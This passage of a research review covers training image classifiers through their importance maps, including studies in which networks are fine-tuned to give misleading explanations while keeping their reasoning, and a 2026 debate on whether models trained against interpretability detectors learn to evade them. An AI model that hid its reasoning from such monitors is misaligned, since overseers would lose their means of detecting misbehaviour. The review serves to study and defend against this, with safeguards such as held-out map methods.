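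To check what the models relied on, Dembinsky and colleagues also tested them on images containing only the object or only the shortcut. When the shortcut was a square, the ordinary ResNet did better on the square alone than on the object alone, even when the square had matched only half the training images. Sufficiency most reliably shifted this balance towards the object. The map constraints had smaller and less consistent effects.

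Models with better-looking maps therefore did not reliably behave differently. The map constraints shifted importance onto the object mostly in maps that also use gradients. Maps made by covering parts of the image improved less, which suggests that the models had partly learned to produce the right gradients. Conversely, when backgrounds matched 95% of the time, sufficiency improved accuracy and reliance on the object, but a deletion-based measure of the maps' faithfulness fell for all six map-making methods.

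For each objective, Dembinsky and colleagues tried five weights and chose the one with the best accuracy on the test images with random shortcuts. This makes the gains somewhat optimistic, and a developer with only biased images could not choose weights this way. The gains also often came with lower accuracy on images where the shortcut still worked.

### Teachers that do not use the shortcut

The largest improvements come from a student that learns only by matching a teacher's maps. Bassi, Cavalli and Decherchi (2024), in *Explanation is All You Need in Distillation*, introduced this method, later called Training with Explanations Alone. They assume that the teacher is free of the bias. The student trains on biased images without using their labels, and its loss is the difference between the teacher's map $g_T$ and its own map $g_S$, averaged over several resolutions:

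$$d(g_T, g_S) = \frac{\lVert g_T - g_S\rVert_1}{\sqrt{\lVert g_T\rVert_1\,\lVert g_S\rVert_1}}$$

The maps come from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes a class score backwards through the network and divides it among the inputs according to their contributions. Half the time, the maps explain the class the teacher predicts. Otherwise they explain a random other class, so that the student also learns why the teacher does not predict it. The student usually starts with a frozen copy of the teacher's last layer.

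In one experiment, the student trained on handwritten digits whose colour revealed their class, while the teacher had trained on randomly coloured digits. In another, the student trained on images in which each class of object always appeared in front of the same type of scene, while the teacher trained on those objects against random noise. The table gives accuracy on test images with unfamiliar colours or scenes, and on test images that paired familiar colours or scenes with the wrong classes.

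| Accuracy (%) | Digits, new colours | Digits, swapped colours | Objects, new scenes | Objects, swapped scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 16.9 | 0.2 | 20.6 | 9.8 |
| Matching the teacher's predictions | 92.6 | 87.3 | 60.7 | 52.4 |
| Matching its gradient maps | 95.6 | 87.7 | 17.7 | 16.4 |
| Matching its LRP maps | 98.2 | 98.3 | 71.0 | 69.2 |
| Teacher | 98.7 | 98.7 | 71.4 | 71.4 |

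Most of the improvement comes from having an unbiased teacher. Matching its predictions, without any maps, achieved 93% of the gain on digits with new colours and 80% of the gain on objects in new scenes. The LRP maps added 6 points on the digits and 10 on the objects, and more when the colours or scenes were swapped. They also made training less sensitive to its settings. When Bassi and colleagues reduced the learning rate tenfold on the digits, students that matched predictions lost 37.5 points of accuracy between familiar and swapped colours, up from 12.7. The loss for students that matched LRP maps stayed at about one point. This is useful when there are no unbiased images to choose the settings with.

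The kind of map mattered a great deal. Students that matched gradient maps did not learn the object task properly, reaching only 28% even in familiar scenes. Penalising importance in the background, as Ross and colleagues do, gave 12.7% in new scenes, worse than ordinary training.

The advantage of maps almost disappeared in a third experiment, on two breeds of dog that wore different ties. The teacher was CLIP, and the last layer of the student also learned from CLIP's predictions. On dogs without ties, students trained with LRP maps reached 81.2%, compared with 80.2% for students that learned from predictions alone and 78.2% for ordinary training. CLIP reached 96%.

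The digit result does not carry over to multiplying pixels by importance scores. LRP gives each colour channel a separate, signed score, so the teacher's map can show that the red in a red 3 should not count. An ordinary importance map has one score per pixel, so multiplying a red digit by it changes the digit's brightness but leaves it red.

Two other studies suggest that a teacher's predictions may not be enough to keep a student from using a shortcut. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues trained students on bird photographs in which water birds always appeared over water and land birds over land. In the examples they show, students that learned only from the teacher's predictions relied on the background and misclassified birds shown over the opposite one. Students that also matched the teacher's maps relied on the bird and classified these images correctly. *Investigating the Robustness of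 Subtask Distillation under Spurious Correlation* reports that a planted shortcut made students' maps less similar to their teacher's, and in the worst case the two were negatively correlated. Only students trained with the paper's method, SubDistill, kept a positive correlation.

### Expert masks and clean test images

Tao and Shokri tested whether correct masks protect a model from shortcuts in small datasets. Their method, described earlier, makes a network's features for a plain image resemble its features for a masked copy. They added a square to the top-left corner of every fox drawing and the top-right corner of every cat drawing in the training set, then tested on drawings without squares.

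| Accuracy on drawings without squares (%) | Labels only | Gradient penalty | Tao and Shokri's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 training images, no squares | 59.4 | 61.0 | 75.0 |
| 50 training images with squares | 62.0 | 57.3 | 72.9 |
| 1,000 training images, no squares | 83.7 | 81.5 | 90.3 |
| 1,000 training images with squares | 60.1 | 60.5 | 72.8 |

Without squares, adding training images gave much of the same benefit as the masks. With squares, 1,000 images were no better than 50, because every new image contained the same shortcut. The masks therefore kept their value as the dataset grew. They reduced the shortcut's effect but did not remove it. With masks and 1,000 images, accuracy was still 17.5 points lower than without squares. The gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues made little difference.

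Tao and Shokri also report a gain from 69.8% to 87.8% on bird photographs with coloured squares. This is weaker evidence about shortcuts because the gain was almost the same without the squares (68.4% to 86.0%), so the networks were probably not using them.

Correct masks can also improve generalisation without improving the model's maps. In *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) trained networks to detect enlarged hearts and pneumonia in chest X-rays. For enlarged hearts, they combined images from two sources and drew 90% of the sick patients in the training data from one source. For pneumonia, they linked the disease to the direction of the X-ray in the same way. They reversed these links in the test data, and also made versions of both datasets without any link.

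They compared several uses of masks. One control, "Masked", trained a network on images with the pixels outside the mask shuffled, then tested it on ordinary images. Among these studies, this setup is the closest to LeaSE's equations, which train the audience on weighted images and validate it on ordinary ones. GradMask and the penalty of Ross and colleagues (RRR) constrain the network's gradients. ActDiff, which is similar to Tao and Shokri's method, penalises differences between the internal features of masked and unmasked images.

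The table gives the AUC, where guessing scores 0.5. "Overlap" measures how closely the gradient map matches the mask in the linked datasets, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match.

| Training | Hearts, AUC with link | Hearts, overlap | Hearts, AUC without link | Pneumonia, AUC with link | Pneumonia, overlap | Pneumonia, AUC without link |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.93 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.76 |
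| Masked | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.07 | 0.50 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.08 | 0.60 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.75 |
| RRR | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.93 | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.75 |

ActDiff generalised best on pneumonia, although its maps overlapped slightly less with the diseased regions than the ordinary network's. GradMask had the best pneumonia maps but did no better than guessing. Viviano and colleagues found no positive relationship between overlap and AUC on the X-rays, and they doubt that importance maps can show whether a model has learned a shortcut.

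Training on masked images helped when the shortcut reversed but hurt when there was none. On pneumonia without a shortcut, it reduced the AUC from 0.76 to chance. The 0.07 gain on hearts is only about twice its standard error over ten runs. Viviano and colleagues also used validation images with the reversed shortcut to choose settings and decide when to stop training, which a developer unaware of the shortcut could not do.

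Viviano and colleagues also made a synthetic dataset that helps explain the mismatch between maps and accuracy. The class was the number of crosses in an image (one or two), but in the training images a box in a bottom corner also revealed the class. The network trained on masked images learned to count the crosses, yet its maps still marked the box. It never saw the box in training, so it had no chance to learn to ignore it. They suggest that filters learned inside a mask may respond to similar patterns outside it.

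### Random regions and human regions

In visual question answering, a model answers a question about an image, and the shortcut is often in the question. If most training questions that begin "What colour" have the answer "white", a model can answer "white" without using the image. Several methods try to prevent this by making the model's importance map match the regions people consider relevant. Two of them, HINT and SCR, raised accuracy by 8 to 10 points on a benchmark where the common answers differ between training and test.

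In *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020) replaced the human cues with irrelevant or random ones. They made the irrelevant cues by reversing the human scores. The last column gives results on a second dataset, where the common answers stay the same between training and test.

| Accuracy (%) | HINT, answers change | SCR, answers change | HINT, answers stay the same |
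|---|---|---|---|
| No cues | 40.1 | 40.1 | 64.4 |
| Human cues | 48.2 | 49.1 | 61.3 |
| Irrelevant cues | 48.0 | 49.2 | 60.3 |
| Fixed random cues | 48.1 | 49.1 | 59.5 |
| New random cues in every epoch | 48.1 | 49.2 | 59.4 |

When the answers changed, the type of cue made no significant difference. All the cues also lowered accuracy on the training data, by 8 to 14 points. Shrestha and colleagues concluded that the methods work by making the model rely less on how common each answer is. To test this, they dropped the cues and, alongside normal training, trained the model to give every answer a score of zero on 1% of the training data. The model reached 48.9% accuracy.

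The human cues somewhat changed how the model used the image. With HINT, they led to better agreement with the relevant regions than the other cues did, though only 30% of correct answers relied most on one of the three most relevant regions. HINT also scored about two points higher with human cues than with random ones when the answers stayed the same, but SCR did not.

Quintin, who reviewed these experiments on the Alignment Forum, guesses that even random cues shrink the model's gradients and so make its behaviour smoother. That could also help against shortcuts in images. But the shortcuts in these experiments were in the question, where a map of the image cannot mark them, so the results do not show that random maps would work as well as correct ones against an image shortcut such as a coloured square.

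In *VisFIS*, Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022) replied that human maps can help if training uses them in more than one way. They combined the four objectives that Dembinsky and colleagues later tested separately. Their models receive a list of detected objects instead of pixels, and the objectives that alter the input replace some objects' features with a constant. The results below are for questions whose common answers had changed. CLEVR-XAI has computer-generated images with exact masks of the relevant objects, and the other two datasets use photographs.

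| Accuracy (%) | CLEVR-XAI | GQA | VQA-HAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 36.8 | 31.8 | 28.8 |
| Random objects hidden | 39.1 | 31.7 | 29.3 |
| VisFIS, correct maps | 43.8 | 34.9 | 31.2 |
| VisFIS, random maps | 33.3 | 29.9 | 27.5 |

Unlike HINT, VisFIS needed the correct maps. With random maps, it did worse than training on labels alone, probably because they often trained the model to ignore the object the question was about. Hiding random objects is a better control for regularisation, since it does not give the model wrong guidance. VisFIS still beat this control by 4.7 points on CLEVR-XAI. For the sufficiency objective alone, the content of the maps mattered less. Keeping the relevant objects raised accuracy by 4.1 points, and keeping random ones raised it by 2.3.

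Alignment with the correct maps raised accuracy by 4.8 points in this experiment, slightly more than sufficiency did and much more than Dembinsky and colleagues found for map constraints. This may be because each question is about particular objects among several, so the maps teach the model how to connect words to objects. A model can learn much less from an outline when the image shows a single garment.

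Ying and colleagues also examined when plausible maps accompany correct answers. They sorted four million test predictions by how faithful the maps were, measured by keeping or removing the objects the maps marked. Among the most faithful maps, the chance of a correct answer rose from about 12.5% for the least plausible to about 90% for the most plausible. Among unfaithful maps, plausibility made practically no difference. These are correlations, but one would expect them if only the faithful maps show what the model used.

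Even when maps are faithful, their plausibility is not a good way to choose between models. The correlation between a model's average plausibility and its accuracy was only 0.14 (±0.19). The complete VisFIS method had the best accuracy on CLEVR-XAI, but its maps agreed less with the correct ones than the maps of the model trained on labels alone did (rank correlations of 0.23 and 0.29). Accuracy on familiar questions predicted accuracy on changed ones with a correlation of 0.86, and adding three measures of whether the model used the right evidence did not improve the prediction.

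Making the maps more robust during training may help. Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025) argue in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* that unreliable maps are a poor training signal. Their training objective makes the maps more robust while discouraging shortcuts, and it reduced test errors by 20% compared with the best earlier methods.

### Learning from a model that uses the shortcut

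The nearest experiment to training an audience with a shortcut-using explainer turns the explainer's map into a warning. Mitchell, Martínez del Rincón and McLaughlin (2024), in *UnLearning from Experience to Avoid Spurious Correlations*, train two networks side by side on the same biased images. The first trains normally and tends to learn the shortcut. The second learns from the labels, but an extra term in its loss pulls its gradient map $g_2$ towards the opposite of the first network's map $g_1$:

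$$\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{CE} + (1-\lambda)\,\big\lVert N(-g_1) - N(g_2)\big\rVert_2^2$$

$N$ divides a map by its largest absolute value. The method assumes that the shortcut is easier to learn than the real task, so that the first network's map mostly shows the shortcut. The method resembles the "find-another-explanation" variant of Ross and colleagues, except that the formula, taken literally, pushes the second network to treat the shortcut as evidence against the class it indicates rather than to ignore it, because gradients have signs. The classification loss counteracts this, because the shortcut still predicts the training labels.

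On handwritten digits with the label encoded in the top-left corner, the second network reached 95% accuracy on test images without the code, compared with 85% for ordinary training. On digits whose colours revealed their class, accuracy rose only from 21% to 40%, as one would expect when the shortcut and the digit occupy the same pixels. The method lowered accuracy from 99% to 97% on ordinary digits, where the first network had no shortcut to learn and its map showed the right evidence.

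Mitchell and colleagues also used birds on misleading backgrounds. Accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background rose from 60% to 89%, while average accuracy fell from 97.3% to 89.6%. They used a pretrained network here and compared gradients at its last layer, not at the pixels. When they trained a network from scratch with pixel gradients, accuracy on the worst combination rose from 23.5% to 50.7%, which is about chance for two classes. They chose the settings using validation images for which they knew both the bird and the background. They did not test random maps, so regularisation could explain part of the gains.

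### Weighting the input or constraining the map

The studies use maps in different ways, though all of them test the finished model on plain images.

| Study | Source of the maps | Use in training |
|---|---|---|
| Dembinsky and colleagues | True object outlines | Altered input and constrained map, tested separately |
| Bassi and colleagues | Teacher without the shortcut | Constrained map |
| Tao and Shokri | People who know the rule | Features matched to those of a masked image |
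| Viviano and colleagues | Experts, or a circle over the chest | Altered input, matched features and constrained map, tested separately |
| Shrestha and colleagues | People, or random | Constrained map |
| Ying and colleagues | People, exact object masks, or random | Altered input and constrained map, separately and combined |
| Mitchell and colleagues | Model that uses the shortcut | Map constrained to be the opposite |

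None of these studies multiplies the image by a soft importance map. Those that alter the input replace or shuffle whole regions, which removes a shortcut more thoroughly than dimming it. A coloured square at a fifth of its normal brightness still reveals the class, and a network can make up for the dimming with larger weights. Dembinsky and colleagues and Ying and colleagues also train on plain images, which prepares their models for the test. The "Masked" control of Viviano and colleagues lacks this advantage, as does a model trained only on weighted images. The control's pneumonia result without a shortcut shows how much performance can drop.

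Results for constrained maps carry over even less directly. A network under such a constraint can reduce its loss by changing its map more than its behaviour, as seems to have happened with the clothes. An audience that receives weighted images can't do this, because its own map is not part of the loss. Random maps also have different effects in the two methods. They may make the model smoother when used as a constraint, while random weights on the input are closer to hiding random objects, which helped a little on CLEVR-XAI. Each method therefore needs its own random control.

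### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have trained an audience on images weighted by the maps of an explainer that relies on a known shortcut. The clothing images would suit such a study well. One explainer would train on images where the coloured square matches the class 95% of the time, and another on images with random squares. Each explainer would then make maps for a new set of biased images, using the classes it predicts. Neither would have trained on those images, so the maps could not contain memorised labels.

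Separate audiences would train on the new images weighted by the biased explainer's maps, the unbiased explainer's maps, the true outlines, or a uniform map with the same average score. Another group would get the biased explainer's maps shuffled between images. Because the square is always in the same corner, the shuffled maps would still brighten that corner. If they had the same effect as the matched maps, brightening the corner would be enough to explain the result. A final group would use the biased explainer's maps with each score subtracted from one, to test whether hiding the explainer's evidence works better than highlighting it.

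Each audience would classify weighted and plain versions of test images with random squares. It would also classify images with only the garment or only the square, to show which it relied on. With 5,000 test images, the sampling error for one model would be at most 0.7 percentage points, so a few random seeds per group should be enough to detect differences of several points.

If the maps pass the shortcut on, the audience with the biased maps should do worse on weighted test images than the one with uniform maps. The result on plain images is harder to predict, since in the two-feature example the audience could favour either the object or the shortcut. With a 95% match the two are strongly correlated, so the preference for the shortcut is more likely to survive. Repeating the experiment at 50% and 80% would show how strong a shortcut must be before hiding the marked pixels works better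 than highlighting them.

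## What happens to the explanations once models are trained through them?

Developers use importance maps to check models, for example to see whether a classifier recognises cows by the grass around them. The check is most informative when the maps played no part in producing the model. If a model was trained or selected through its own maps, they are no longer independent evidence about it, a condition called entanglement. A map that marks the cow may then mean that the classifier uses the cow, or only that training favoured classifiers whose maps mark cows.

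The amount of entanglement depends on what an audience's results can change. The results change nothing when researchers compute maps of a finished model and score them, as Pruthi and colleagues did with their students. The results can also change how the maps are made while the explained model stays fixed. In LeaSE and SANAS, the results change the explained model itself.

### Tuning the maps and leaving the model alone

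Fernandes, Treviso and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Scaffold*, turned the test by Pruthi and colleagues into a training objective. A student model learns to predict a teacher model's answers with the help of the teacher's maps. Training then adjusts the method that produces the maps, based on how well the student predicts.

The teacher is a transformer, which contains many attention heads, and each head gives a score to every word or image patch. The map is a weighted mixture of these scores:

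$$E_\phi(x) = \mathrm{softmax}\Big(\sum_h \lambda_h\, s_h(x)\Big)$$

Here $s_h(x)$ holds the scores from head $h$, and the weights $\lambda_h$ are positive or zero and sum to one. The map-maker's parameters $\phi$ determine these weights, which are the same for every input. Training consists of two nested problems:

$$\theta^*(\phi) = \arg\min_\theta\; \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{sim}}(\theta) + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{expl}}(\theta, \phi), \qquad \phi^* = \arg\min_\phi\; \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{sim}}(\theta^*(\phi))$$

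$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{sim}}$ measures the student's disagreement with the teacher's predictions, and $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{expl}}$ measures the difference between their maps. The student's weights $\theta$ minimise both losses on the training examples. The map-maker then minimises only $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{sim}}$, on other examples for which the student receives no maps. As in LeaSE, a single gradient step approximates the student's full training.

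The table shows how often students agreed with the teacher on new examples. The figures are medians of five students.

| Agreement with the teacher (%) | Film reviews, 500 examples | Film reviews, 2,000 examples | CIFAR-100, 2,250 examples | CIFAR-100, 9,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No maps | 81.7 | 84.8 | 81.2 | 85.2 |
| Equal mixture of all heads | 83.0 | 90.1 | 82.5 | 85.9 |
| Learned mixture | 91.5 | 92.8 | 83.1 | 86.0 |

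On film reviews, learning the mixture helped a lot, especially with few examples. On images, it improved on the equal mixture by about half a point with 2,250 examples and by almost nothing with 9,000. On a third task, estimating translation quality, the learned mixture raised the correlation between student and teacher from 0.77 to 0.86 with 4,200 examples. A simple gradient map did nearly as well with that many examples, and slightly better than the learned mixture with 8,400.

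These scores may be a little optimistic. The equations use the same symbol for the examples that tune the map-maker and those that score the students. If the experiments also used the same examples for both, the map-maker could have overfit to them, though having only 48 heads to weight would limit this in the film-review model.

Fernandes and colleagues note that some earlier learned explainers leaked the label through "trivial protocols", such as marking only punctuation. The design here makes such leakage difficult because it uses the same mixture of heads for every input and gives the student no map at test time. A head whose attention already differs between classes could still reveal the class to the student during training.

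In the human study, three volunteers ranked four kinds of map for CIFAR-100 images by how closely each matched the way they would explain a similar decision. They ranked the learned maps first, which makes those the most plausible of the four. But the volunteers did not try to predict the teacher's answers, so the study doesn't show that people learn anything from the maps.

The teacher never changes, so its other maps remain independent evidence. A developer who doubts the learned maps can cover parts of the image and see how the teacher responds, and the tuning will not have affected the result.

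### Useful maps and faithful maps

LeaSE removes this protection because its last stage uses the audience's performance to update the explainer's architecture through a chain of derivatives. Hosseini and Xie describe this stage as the explainer learning again from that performance. They argue in *Saliency-Aware Neural Architecture Search* that the method also offers a way to evaluate maps, by checking whether they improve classification.

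An example from *Classifier-Agnostic Saliency Map Extraction* (Żołna, Geras and Cho, 2018) shows why this check can't establish that maps are faithful. Suppose every image consists of two identical copies of a photograph, side by side. One classifier uses only the left copy, another uses only the right, and they are equally accurate. An audience could learn just as much from a map that marks either copy, so its success doesn't show which one the explainer uses. An explainer that used the left copy could mark the right one instead without reducing what the audience learns.

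Maps can also succeed without marking any relevant pixels. A map may leak the label, which helps if the validation images are weighted, or add noise that acts as regularisation, as random words may have done for one of Pruthi and colleagues' students. The search uses only a loss and its gradient, which do not show why a map helped.

Entanglement can make a map weaker evidence of what a classifier relies on, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose half of all candidate classifiers rely on the object and half on the background. Suppose also that after ordinary training, the maps mark the object for 90% of the classifiers that rely on it and 10% of those that rely on the background. A classifier whose map marks the object then has a 90% chance of relying on it. If training through the maps raises the two shares to 95% and 60%, that chance falls to 61%.

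The same training may also have improved the classifiers. If 80% of them now rely on the object, a map that marks the object raises the chance that a classifier relies on it only from 80% to 86%. The maps are then less informative, and the developer needs another test to find out that the models have improved.

The entanglement is probably mild in LeaSE because the final network trains from scratch without any maps. SANAS also uses maps in the finished system, so their reliability matters more there.

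### What the checks on SANAS's maps establish

As Hosseini and Xie replaced more of the network's layers with random weights, the rank correlation between the original and new maps fell steadily. The maps therefore depend on the network's weights and don't just trace the edges in the photograph, but they could still mark the wrong pixels.

The test also lacks a baseline. SANAS makes its maps with an adversarial attack, so they may change with the attack's starting point even when the network stays the same. Comparing two maps of the same trained network, made from different starting points, would show how much of the fall in correlation comes from the random weights.

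The human ratings measure plausibility. With P-DARTS, SANAS's maps averaged 4.07 out of 5, compared with 3.26 for the ordinary search and at most 3.59 for the competing methods. The three raters agreed well (a kappa of 0.71, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance), so the maps probably look more sensible.

However, the raters could not know which pixels the network had used. The competing methods also compute their maps differently, so the ratings may reflect the type of map more than the network. Using one type of map for every network would separate these two effects.

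Hosseini and Xie warn that incorrect maps could mislead people in uses such as medical diagnosis. Incorrect maps that look plausible would be the most dangerous, because a doctor would have no reason to question them.

### The case for fitting a model to its maps

Training through maps can also make them more accurate, by changing the model until it behaves as the map indicates. Ismail, Feizi and Corrada Bravo (2021), in *Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training*, start from the idea that a pixel with a low score should not matter. At each training step, their method computes the gradient map of an input $X$ and replaces the $k$ lowest-scoring features with random values, which gives $\tilde X$. The network then minimises

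$$\mathcal{L}(f(X), y) + \lambda\, D_{KL}\big(f(X)\,\Vert\, f(\tilde X)\big)$$

where $D_{KL}$ measures the difference between the network's predictions for the two inputs. The second term is small only if replacing the low-scoring features leaves the predictions almost unchanged. It therefore constrains the network's behaviour, whereas a loss that only compares maps constrains their appearance.

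Training uses only the simple gradient map, so other kinds of map provide a partly independent test. The first row of the table gives the average fall in the network's confidence after deleting the words that the map ranks highest. The other rows compare the maps' precision with that of random scores on ten synthetic time-series datasets in which the informative values are known. Higher values are better in every row.

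| Ordinary → saliency-guided training | Gradient | Integrated gradients | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, fall in confidence | 0.200 → 0.240 | 0.265 → 0.306 | 0.198 → 0.256 |
| Time series, convolutional network | 0.106 → 0.168 | 0.233 → 0.291 | 0.088 → 0.155 |
| Time series, transformer | −0.054 → −0.062 | 0.061 → 0.044 | −0.018 → −0.046 |

The time series are the best evidence because the correct maps are known. The convolutional network's maps improved with all six methods that Ismail and colleagues tried, but the transformer's became less precise with five of the six. On two other text datasets, the changes were small, and the words the maps marked preserved the prediction less well than randomly chosen words did. Training is also slower, with each pass through CIFAR-10 taking 75 seconds instead of 24.

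Bertoin, Zouitine and colleagues (2022), in *Look where you look! Saliency-guided Q-networks for generalization in visual Reinforcement Learning*, applied a similar idea to agents that choose actions from camera images. A Q-network estimates the future reward $Q(s,a)$ of taking action $a$ when the image is $s$. Their method adds the loss

$$\big[Q(s,a) - Q(s \odot M, a)\big]^2$$

where the mask $M$ keeps only the pixels that score highest in the network's own map. This multiplies the image by a map, as LeaSE does, but the network also trains on the plain image, so it doesn't face unfamiliar inputs when the mask is gone. In a second task, the network has to predict the mask of the original image from an altered copy, which encourages it to recognise the important pixels when colours or backgrounds change.

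Bertoin and colleagues report much better generalisation than earlier methods on a benchmark that changes the images' appearance. They acknowledge that the method depends on reasonably good initial maps. If early maps mark a shortcut, the loss will strengthen the agent's reliance on it.

Quintin, whose review covers the Q-networks, suspected "some sort of confounder" because the gains were so large, but still concluded that optimising a model to fit its map method is probably a good idea. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce the most interpretable model possible, and a good map has properties that training can enforce. For example, disturbing low-scoring pixels should affect the output less than disturbing high-scoring ones. Enforcing this doesn't guarantee a correct map, but it rules out many incorrect ones. Quintin also observed that the best-performing methods, including VisFIS, often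 train the model to match its maps.

### Changing the maps and keeping the behaviour

Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, showed that training can also make maps wrong on purpose. They fine-tuned three ImageNet classifiers with the usual classification loss plus a penalty on the maps. One version of the penalty pulls every map $h_i$ towards the same target $m$, which marks only the border of the image:

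$$\mathcal{L}_C + \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{d}\,\lVert h_i - m\rVert_2^2$$

Here $d$ is the number of scores in a map. The formula resembles the losses that train a student's map to match a teacher's, but its target is a useless map. Other versions lowered the scores of the pixels that had originally ranked highest, moved the map's centre, or swapped the maps for "African elephant" and "fire truck" in pictures that contained both.

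Across all versions, accuracy fell by 0.2 to 3.1 percentage points. With the border penalty on Grad-CAM, the maps for 82% to 97% of 10,000 validation images met Heo and colleagues' criterion for successful manipulation. The networks had not trained on these images, so they had learned to produce misleading maps for new images too.

Heo and colleagues tested whether a network's reasoning had changed along with its maps after they suppressed its highest Grad-CAM scores. They disturbed regions of each image in the order given by the original network's map, and the predictions of the original and manipulated networks deteriorated almost identically. The manipulated network's own map was a worse guide to its predictions than a random order. The manipulated network apparently still relied on much the same evidence, but its map highlighted other regions.

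In another example, the maps of a classifier that predicts people's income showed heavy reliance on race and sex. After fine-tuning, the maps no longer showed this, though accuracy barely changed. Grad-CAM also passes the random-weights test that Hosseini and Xie used for SANAS, so passing that test does not protect against this kind of manipulation.

Heo and colleagues deliberately trained networks to give misleading explanations, and nothing suggests that LeaSE or SANAS produces such networks by accident. Weaker versions of the problem do occur unintentionally. For example, Dembinsky and colleagues' map constraints mainly improved gradient-based maps.

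### Explanations that follow a changing model

A recent experiment with language models had a more encouraging result. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict how their own answer would change without part of the input, such as a hint about the answer to a multiple-choice question. These explanations are sentences rather than maps, and the researchers could check them by removing the hint and asking again.

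The training labels described the original model's behaviour, and some became out of date as the model's behaviour changed during training. When the old and new behaviour differed, the trained models' explanations matched the new behaviour 79% of the time for hints, 82% for moral judgements of personal stories, and 63% for refusals of requests. A model that had only memorised its labels would have kept describing the original behaviour.

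The explanations followed the model as it changed only when a second loss kept its answers close to the original ones. Without that loss, they fitted the original model better than the current one. In another test, Guo and colleagues replaced the labels at every step so that a chosen share agreed with the model's current behaviour. The explanations followed the model when at least about 70% of the labels agreed, but not when 60% did.

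That threshold isn't a general rule. Labels from a different model, which agreed with the original model's labels only 53% of the time, still produced explanations that followed the trained model's own behaviour, though their accuracy fell from 88% to 69%. An experiment with different learning rates also gave evidence that agreement isn't the only cause.

Guo and colleagues then looked for a mechanism shared by the model's answers and explanations. They copied internal activity from one input to another, position by position, and measured the effect on the answer and on the explanation. The two effects correlated at 0.89 in the model whose explanations followed its behaviour, and at 0.53 in the model trained without the second loss. The model seems to use some of the same computation to answer and to explain.

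These results may differ from those of Heo and colleagues because the targets differed. Guo and colleagues trained each model on explanations that were mostly true of it, so the model could predict them efficiently by using its own computation. Heo and colleagues used a map of the image border, which was false for nearly every image, so the network could match it only by producing maps that didn't reflect how it classified the images. If this also holds for image classifiers, a teacher's maps should be safer targets when the student already relies on similar pixels. Nobody has tested this with importance maps, and Guo and colleagues trained each model on only one kind of task.

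### The 2026 debate about training on interpretability

AI safety researchers have a broader version of the same disagreement. Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools, proposes in *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (2026) to use them to control what a model learns from each training example. It hopes, for example, to let a model learn arithmetic from a text written in pirate language without learning to talk like a pirate.

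The usual objection is that a model trained against a detector may learn to evade it. *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (Steven Byrnes, 2026) quotes two versions. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2022 that optimising against a detector of bad thoughts partly makes thoughts better and partly makes bad ones harder to detect. In 2025, Zvi Mowshowitz called the practice "the most forbidden technique" because it destroys the tool developers need to detect misbehaviour.

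Goodfire accepts that simple versions fail. If developers just delete an unwanted direction from the gradient, the model learns the same thing another way. But Goodfire reports reducing hallucinations with a probe, a small classifier that reads a network's internal activity. The probe runs on a frozen copy of the model and provides the reward for training the current one. The method kept working over billions of tokens of training, and the probe could still detect hallucinations in the trained model.

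Byrnes agrees that the objection applies to ordinary language models but defends a different design, inspired by the human brain. In this design, a system has separate parts for beliefs and desires, and the interpretability tool reads the beliefs. The tool's output affects the reward, which changes only the desires, so training does not directly push the beliefs to become unreadable. Byrnes later added a correction saying that if a deceptive plan that the tool misses arises by chance, the reward can still reinforce it.

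Both proposals are meant to keep training from changing the network being explained. *Learning to Scaffold* does this completely by keeping its teacher fixed, but in LeaSE the audience model's loss still changes the architecture of the network that makes the maps.

### Safeguards

**Held-out map methods.** A developer can train through one kind of map and inspect the model with another. Heo and colleagues' results show how well this would detect deliberate manipulation. The table gives the share of validation images on which each kind of map met their criterion after training with the border penalty. A low figure for a map that training did not target means that this map would probably have exposed the manipulation.

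| Network and map used in training | Grad-CAM (%) | LRP (%) | Gradient (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19, Grad-CAM | 89.2 | 5.8 | 0.0 |
| ResNet50, Grad-CAM | 97.3 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| DenseNet121, Grad-CAM | 81.8 | 0.4 | 92.1 |
| VGG19, LRP | 0.8 | 87.5 | 66.8 |
| ResNet50, LRP | 42.1 | 83.2 | 81.1 |
| DenseNet121, LRP | 35.7 | 26.6 | 88.2 |

Checking with LRP would have exposed all three manipulations of Grad-CAM, but checking with the gradient would have missed one of them and most of the manipulations of LRP. All three methods use gradients or something similar, which may be why manipulating one can also alter the others. Maps made by covering parts of the image are a better choice for the held-out method because they depend directly on the network's outputs. Goodfire suggests a similar division, with tools that need little compute for training and tools that need more for testing, but warns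 that tools with shared assumptions may fail together.

Quintin proposes a way to measure which map methods are hardest to fool. Developers would label every feature that could solve a task, then penalise the model until its map gives those features almost no importance. The model can stay accurate only by using the features without the map revealing it, so a large loss of accuracy indicates that the map method is hard to fool. Heo and colleagues' experiments come close to this test. Fooling SmoothGrad convincingly lowered top-5 accuracy (the share of images with the right class among the network's five best guesses) by about 10 points, compared with at most 1.6 points in the main experiments.

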